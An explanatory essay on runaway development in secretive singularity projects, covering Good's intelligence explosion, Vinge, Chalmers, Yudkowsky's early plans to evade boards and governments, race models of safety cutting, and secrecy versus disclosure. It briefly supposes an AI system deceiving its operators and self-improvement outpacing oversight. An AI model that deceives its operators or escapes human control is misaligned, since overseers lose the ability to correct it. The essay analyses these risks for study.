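# Runaway development in secretive projects aimed at a technological singularity

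## What is a secretive singularity project, and what would it mean for one to run away?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. A singularity project is an organised attempt to reach that point, in practice by building artificial intelligence (AI) that can take over the work of improving AI. A company that sets out to build machines better than its own researchers at AI research is pursuing the same goal, even if it doesn't call it a singularity. Such a project would worry outsiders because they might not be able to see what it was doing, and because it might be impossible for anyone to stop.

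### Good's argument

The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked on it for several years, and his early versions are more concrete than the famous one. The report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) describes a machine designing a better machine, followed by either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good filled in the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever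 had before. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

The most quoted version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit this condition. Good still favored building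 the machine early, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

Good's term "intelligence explosion" is still used for a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The process behind the loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or design their successors. This process could continue for a long time without an explosion if each round brought only a small gain. Whether it speeds up or peters out depends on how much improvement each extra unit of research effort produces. How fast progress must be to count as an explosion is a matter of convention. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set no threshold in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* because they consider any exact speed fairly arbitrary.

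The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into steps, so that a doubter can say which one fails:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

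Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

Chalmers also distinguishes a second idea, the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit on speed.

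### Vinge, the word "singularity", and the doubters

By the late 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in conversation of an approaching "singularity", a point in the acceleration of technology beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence. He wrote that such intelligence would speed up progress and produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, forcing people to discard their models of the future. Without it, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. The routes he considered were AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030 and thought it might surprise even the researchers involved, one of whom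 he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

People have since used the term "singularity" more loosely. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences) from a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). He treats Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense, which lies between the two. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which sounds closer to the loose sense than to Good's intelligence explosion.

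Many technologists and academics have disputed that a singularity is plausible, including the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Roger Penrose and Gordon Moore, whose law about the steady improvement of chips is often cited by believers. Penrose objects that no computer can reproduce human thought. His objection matters less than it may seem, because Good's argument requires only machines that do the design work well, whether or not they think as people do.

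Diminishing returns are a more serious difficulty. A cleverer machine also faces harder problems, and if their difficulty grows faster than its intelligence, the loop slows down. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher, has argued that self-improving machines would run into limits on the size and speed of computers, and so would end up in the same place as ordinary progress, only a bit sooner. Good had already allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, much as a business or a country can be too large, though he thought there was probably no ceiling. Another worry, which Chalmers concedes, is that the argument assumes intelligence is a single thing that one can measure and compare across systems.

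In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely that the intelligence-explosion argument was broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates today's large language models, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. Believers in the argument have a poor record of predicting dates. Good's predicted date of 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and so did the end of the twentieth century, by which time he had thought one more likely than not. The period Vinge predicted has about four years left.

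### The people who wanted to bring it about

By the end of the 1990s a few people had moved on from predicting a singularity to planning one. The word "singularitarian" already meant someone who believed that technology would cause a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, redefined it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to mean an activist who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable "and who works to that end". He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to get there "as fast as possible". He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. In his view, delay would not remove that choice, and people would die of old age in the meantime. Delay would also require coercion, which would probably push the key technologies into secret work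 by rogue states or terrorists.

A companion document, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. It proposed building a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person but would redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Volunteers would write much of the code in public, and the organisation behind it would publish its accounts, including staff salaries. But Yudkowsky also hoped to reach the singularity without it ever becoming a public-policy issue. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several offshore locations in case a government banned it, and he raised the possibility of going underground. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors who learned that the seed AI was ready and lost their nerve. He thought the ultimate questions should stay with the engineers. After he helped to found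 the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete and that a private research team would now design the seed AI.

Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* (1999), an earlier post to a mailing list, describes how he hoped the day of the singularity would go. The Institute announces that it is testing an AI, in a press release full of technobabble that never uses the word "singularity". At nine in the morning the AI breaks through a bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. The evidence appears on a screen in one room at the Institute "and absolutely nowhere else". By two in the afternoon the singularity has reached the whole planet, leaving "No time to panic".

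None of this happened, and the Institute later stopped trying to hasten the singularity and began to worry about it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The early documents still show Yudkowsky's motives. He wanted everyone to share in the result and was not after money. He treated directors, legislators and the public as obstacles because he believed that speed would save the world, and a well-meaning developer today could reason the same way.

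### What counts as secretive

A secretive singularity project could take several forms. One is a frontier developer (a company or state body building the most capable AI systems of its time) that sells some of its models but withholds the best. It may use the withheld models in its own research, a practice known as internal deployment. Another is a start-up that has investors and researchers but no product for customers or independent testers to try. A third, the most familiar from history, is a classified state programme.

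A secretive singularity project can conceal its existence, methods, capabilities or risks, and it can conceal some of these while disclosing others.

Concealing a project's existence is the most complete form of secrecy, and the hardest for a private company to maintain, because it has to hire people and raise money. It also does the most to prevent objections, since nobody can inspect or regulate a project they have never heard of. Companies routinely conceal their methods, and there can be a good safety reason to do so, because anyone can follow published instructions for a dangerous technology. If a project conceals only its methods, outsiders can still ask what its systems do.

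If a developer conceals capabilities, outsiders can't tell how powerful its systems are. Legislators and rivals then plan around the systems they can see, while the developer works with something stronger. A developer could also disclose capabilities but conceal risks, for example by publishing every impressive test score and leaving out the test in which the system deceived its operators. The people who would bear the harm would then know how powerful the system was, but not that they had reason to object.

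Yudkowsky's imagined press release shows how the forms of secrecy can mix. The public knows about the Institute and the test, but not what the AI might be able to do within hours.

### Two senses of "runaway"

Runaway development moves faster than those responsible can check, correct or stop it. Vinge's essay describes both a technical and a social form. In the technical form, the technology speeds up its own development, a change Vinge called "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In the social form, people cannot stop the project although some of them want to. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Counting any objector would make the social form too easy to meet,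 so the serious case is one in which directors, regulators or the project's own safety staff want to halt it and can't.

Either kind of runaway can happen without the other. Suppose a company's engineers design every AI system themselves, without help from earlier systems, and finish one a year. The directors have come to think the next system is dangerous, but two rivals are six months behind, and the investors replace any director who votes to pause. This project has run away in the social sense, even though the technology is not accelerating. Now suppose the company's AI does the design work, and successive generations take eight months, four months and two months. No rival is close, the directors control the computers, and the work stops when they order a halt after the third generation. In this case the technology was speeding up its own development, but the directors stayed in charge.

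They were wise not to wait, though. If the halving had continued, all the later generations, however many there were, would have fit into the next two months. A board that meets quarterly could have missed all of them between two meetings, which would have turned a technical runaway into a social one.

A social runaway can happen even if the project's technology never takes off. In Chalmers's terms, it happens when disinclination and active prevention fail as defeaters. So doubts about the singularity, even if they are right, do not remove the whole problem. A project could pursue an impossible goal, escape its overseers along the way, and build something dangerous well short of superintelligence.

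Four causes could push a project towards one kind of runaway or the other. Rivalry gives a developer a reason to skip checks. Secrecy hides signs of trouble from people who might act on them. If only a few people make the decisions, they can press on without persuading anyone else. And research feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, leaves less time to intervene.

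## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety to go faster?

Rivalry can lead a developer to take risks it would never take alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange because it suggests that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

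Both men could mean what they say and still run companies that skimp on safety to save time. A developer that slows down lowers its chance of winning but remains in danger, because a rival may build the same system anyway.

### The race model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this predicament at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and researchers studying AI races still build on the model or dispute it.

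Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's safe success compared with its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. No team in the model is reckless by temperament, and none considers any outcome worse than a disaster.

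Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability. (Hiding capabilities changes the odds, and not always in the direction one would guess.) The best team is ahead of the next by Δ, its lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ, and since its own success is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. So it overtakes only if

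s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team past, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the case of public information.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader began with total safety, the second team could drop to just under 0.8 and win, raising its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader would have to cut its own safety in reply, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.4. The second team would then have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, which would gain it nothing. It values a rival's success at half its own, so a 20 per cent chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40 per cent chance of the rival succeeding. At that point the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity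 of 1, the leader can keep only 0.2 and the probability is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can keep total safety and there is no disaster.

Neither team gains when they cut safety in response to each other. If both had kept total safety, the leader would still have won, for a payoff of 1, and the second team would have received 0.5. After the cuts, they can expect 0.4 and 0.2. Yet neither can do better by becoming more careful alone. The result could also be worse than the formula suggests. If the second team cuts safety more than it needs to, because it panics or misjudges the leader, the leader must make further cuts too or lose.

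### More teams, and skill against risk-taking

The danger is greatest when the race is close. If enmity is still 0.5 but the leader is ahead by 0.05 instead of 0.2, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1.

This is why more teams make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. On average, the gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A high µ means that differences in skill matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping. A low µ means that a mediocre team can win by taking risks. Their formula for the overall probability of disaster gives these values:

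| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Skill matters less (µ = 1), enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1), enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 4), enmity 1 | 23% | 45% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 4), enmity 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

As µ approaches 0, skill hardly matters, and the teams end up taking no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change how much skill matters, because that depends largely on the technology, but they suggested favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. They had more hope of reducing enmity through trust and joint projects, and of persuading teams to merge.

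In newer models that are built differently, having more competitors also raises the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

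### A race that a hair's breadth decides

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small the margin. A team that is slightly behind can therefore turn a certain loss into a certain win by giving up a little safety. A 2018 blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, calls this jump a "cliff" and argues that it drives teams into the race, because any certain gain outweighs an infinitesimal increase in risk.

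Nobody can buy certainty in a real technology race, since a slower team may get lucky. The post therefore lets the chance of winning change smoothly with effort, and derives a rule for two players. A team should move resources from safety to speed only if

A developer that fears disaster still has reason to cut safety to go faster if the relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than the relative loss it expects if the rival wins.

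If the two teams are equally safe, the right-hand side equals the enmity, e. A cut that lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 1 per cent is then worth making only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2 per cent when e is 0.5, or by more than 10 per cent when e is 0.1.

The difference is largest when the teams are level. The original formula then gives zero safety, however little the teams dislike each other. For the smooth version, suppose each percentage point of safety a team gives up adds k percentage points to its chance of winning. Every point of winning chance is worth es to the team, the difference between its own success and its rival's. Cutting safety also raises the risk of disaster, but this matters only in the half of cases where the team wins. The gain and the added risk balance when kes = 1/2, so each team settles at a safety level of s = 1/(2ke), or at total safety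 if that figure is above 1. With an enmity of e = 0.5, level teams keep total safety at k = 1, run a 50 per cent risk of disaster at k = 2, and run an 80 per cent risk at k = 5.

So the claim that a tie destroys all safety does not hold. Enmity still raises the risk, and so does a contest in which small cuts to safety bring large advantages. The risk depends heavily on how much advantage such cuts bring in the real contest, which is unknown.

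In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) separates two reasons for racing: companies compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1 per cent. Removing the contest for leadership first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these outcomes. That share is 69 per cent if the probability of catastrophe under racing is only 25 per cent, and in both cases removing the contest second closes less of the gap.

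These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the speed and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the steepness of the contest so that the companies in his model choose to race at that speed. The model shows what a contest would have to be like to produce such a race, but not whether real companies are in one.

### Safety work that helps a team win

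In the 2013 model, every unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. Some safety work reduces progress much less than that because it also improves the product. For example, customers will pay for a system that follows instructions reliably.

Suppose that a share b of safety work makes up for the delay it causes in this way, so a unit of safety slows a team by only 1 − b. The second team must then cut its safety by Δ/(1 − b) to close the same lead, and the leader can keep s = Δ/(e(1 − b)), up to a maximum of 1. With the earlier lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and b = 0.5, the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If all safety work made up for its delay, a team would gain nothing by cutting it.

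The model's warning still applies to safety work that takes time and does nothing to please customers, such as three months of tests to see whether a system would deceive its operators. Competition would probably lead developers to cut this work first. Customers would have trouble noticing, because the product would meanwhile become more pleasant and dependable to use.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

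The 2013 model accounts for the fact that a disaster would ruin the winner too, since it scores a disaster as 0 for everyone. One objection to the model is that its scoring scale is too short. At an enmity of 1, it treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone, and few people would agree with that.

If a disaster is worth −d instead of 0, the same algebra as before gives s = Δ(1 + d)/e, up to a maximum of 1. This has the same effect as dividing enmity by 1 + d. In the running example, d = 1 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and d = 1.5 raises it to 1. Greater fear of disaster makes the race safer, but a very close race is still dangerous as long as the cliff remains. With d = 1.5 and a lead of only 0.02, the leader's safety can be no higher than 0.1.

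*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the bleaker argument that fear of catastrophe does not affect the decision at all, because a catastrophe that winner and loser would suffer alike is no reason to prefer losing. This holds if the danger is the same whoever wins, but not if going faster adds to the danger, because a team that cuts safety then makes its own victory worth less.

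A developer that considers its competitors careless has much the same reason to race as one that hates them. In the two-player rule from the blog post, the expected loss from a rival's victory depends on how safe the rival is. With an enmity of 0.5, this loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the rival is only half as safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms in their model keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says they do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The article also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too,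 and all of them can end up better off.

In other models, the race is a problem of trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the gains from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

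Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, remove the finish line and let firms change speed at any time. They compare two outcomes, racing and keeping pace with safety research. At low risk, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, the same two firms with the same fears could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Patience and faster progress in safety research both favour restraint.

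*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. In its model, the odds of winning change gradually with a country's lead, the winner's advantage can vary, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat, both race, so this conclusion of the 2013 model does not depend on its cliff in the odds of winning. If they fear catastrophe more, a joint pause becomes stable, though each must trust the other to keep it. With still greater fear, both pause without needing trust. In another case, the front-runner pauses and the country behind races to catch up.

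All these models assume that the players understand their own interests, but they may not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A blog post by AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI developers to chess champions who play furiously at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. The fact that companies are rushing doesn't prove that rushing serves them. Developers who have misjudged the benefits of winning might stop once they see the mistake, whereas those in a real dilemma need some assurance that their rivals will stop too.

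### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

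Unsafe moves added to the risk of a setback that would wipe out all the winner's earnings from the race, while the loser faced no such risk. For a player who always chose unsafe, the risk reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions. Players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance: that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general taste for gambling would predict unsafe choices. Neither came true. They added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them.

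The clearest of the other patterns they found was imitation. In their simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind chose unsafe more often, but this was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, being behind was associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

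In the game, too, a slight lead wins the whole prize, which may help explain why so many people took risks at the 90 per cent level. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would tie and collect 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win the prize at a 10 per cent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units. If both always chose unsafe, each could expect about 7.

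The experiment cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. The players also did not face a shared disaster, since one player's setback left the other unharmed. The results do suggest that caution is easily lost when people respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted differently to the risk and to the rival's moves. Some recalled the rules well but tracked the state of the race poorly, so they are doubtful stand-ins for human players and even more doubtful ones for companies.

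### What experts think of competitive pressure

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. One of the risks was competition in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

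The experts rated it among the most severe risks, at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They thought it had a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than the disasters in most of the race models.

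The figure may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only risks within their own field. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

The experts thought that efforts to reduce risk would work well against competitive pressure. When they assumed that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts, their estimate for competition fell to 7 per cent, while their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell only from 21.5 to 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify what those efforts would be, so each expert may have had different measures in mind.

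## Does secrecy calm a race or make it worse?

In the race described so far, every team can see how capable its rivals are, but real developers often can't. According to the abstract of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the danger grows as teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. On that account, a secretive project would reduce the danger for everyone, although one might expect teams to take more risks when they know less about their rivals.

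### What teams do when they know less

The model has three versions. In the no-information version, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, not even its own. In the private version it knows only its own, and in the public version it knows everyone's. For two teams, the formulas give the probabilities of disaster shown below. As before, µ is the top of the range of capabilities, and a higher µ means skill matters more.

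| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team with no information has, as far as it knows, an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises that chance slightly, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the gain and the loss balance exactly at total safety, so neither team cuts.

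A team that knows its own capability can better judge whether it will win. A weak team loses little by making its AI more dangerous, because it probably won't finish first, and cutting safety gives it some chance of winning. In the first row of the table, each team chooses a safety level equal to two-thirds of its capability: 0.2 for a team with a capability of 0.3, and 0.6 for a team with 0.9. The strong team cuts safety too because it doesn't know whether its rival is just as strong.

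When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the team with a capability of 0.9 learns that its rival has 0.3. Its lead is 0.6, which at an enmity of 0.5 is more than enough for total safety. If the rival has 0.85, the lead is only 0.05, and the team can keep a safety level of only s = 0.1. Without disclosure, it would have chosen 0.6 in both cases. Disclosure therefore removes a 40 per cent risk of disaster in the first case and raises the risk from 40 to 90 per cent in the second.

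Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak, whereas under public information a close contest between the best two is enough. Both situations become rarer as µ rises, but the chance that all n teams are weak falls faster (in proportion to 1/µⁿ, against 1/µ for a close finish), so disclosure does worse in the rows where skill matters more. Under private information, adding teams can even lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because five teams are unlikely to be weak all at once, while under public information the same change raises it from 12 to 27 per cent.

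So the abstract overstates the case against information, because in the first row, disclosing capabilities to rivals lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Secrecy also can't achieve the safest column, since a developer that hides its results from rivals still knows them itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That kind of ignorance diminishes as the science advances, whether or not anyone publishes.

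### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model for two states and gave luck a part in the result. As before, a state's score is its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning now depends on its lead in score and on the decisiveness of the race, m, which measures how reliably a better score brings victory:

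chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where exp is the exponential function. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the formula turns back into the 2013 model, in which the smallest lead wins for certain.

At very low decisiveness, nobody cuts safety, whatever they know, because they would gain too little. Risk rises with decisiveness, with few exceptions. Disclosure lets rivals relax if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut safety if they turn out to be close. In the main worked example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the first effect is stronger up to an m of about 6, so private information is more dangerous below that point and public information is more dangerous above it.

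The balance shifts because luck matters most between evenly matched rivals. They were cutting safety to gain a tiny edge, and once a tiny edge no longer decides the race, they quickly restore their precautions. A weak state that doesn't know how far along its rivals are has less reason to change its behaviour.

But secrecy is not always safer in a highly decisive race. In the first row of the table above, the race is perfectly decisive and disclosure still lowers the risk. Disclosure raises the risk in such a race only when skill matters more than it does in that row.

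Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, as it might if both sides run risky tests. Each side then controls less of the total danger, so it takes less care, and the risk rises no matter what they know about each other.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise favouring disclosure early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and being wary of it near the end. But nobody can measure m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI, and rivals act on what they believe about it. A company convinced that the next breakthrough is certain and close will behave as if the race were decisive, even if it isn't. In a blog summary of the work, the three note that the top AI laboratories published results about capabilities and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of the technology,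 though the reason could equally be that safety work helps to sell products. They also warn readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

They give some historical examples. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States learned that it was in a close race and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. A few chosen cases like these can illustrate the model but can't test it. Their best-documented example, in which secrecy made a race more dangerous, deserves more detail.

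### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. Over the next few years, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in these weapons. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history, describes how analysts tried to count missiles they couldn't see. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The CIA accepted the claim as fact in its papers that year.

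The American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers in February 1960, from which the Air Force partly dissented. Later analysis established the true numbers:

| | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The United States itself had about 40 ICBMs that year.

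The lack of evidence did little to correct the error. The same month, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified a single Soviet launch site. He estimated that a programme on the scale people feared would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left traces. The Air Force concluded instead that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Spy planes had not yet covered large parts of the country, so neither side could prove the other wrong. By August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force), and the estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter judge that these footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

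Trying to find out what the Soviet Union was hiding was itself dangerous. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The loss of the plane ended the flights over Soviet territory.

Satellites and a spy eventually corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, cut the figure for current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still estimated about 50. US intelligence agencies had removed most of the error even though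 they believed they had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States built up its missiles quickly because it thought it was behind, and the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing its real strength. The timing only partly supports this account. The American force grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of the growth came after Washington had learned it was not behind. Plans made before then may explain some of the later growth, but the mistaken estimate can't explain all of it.

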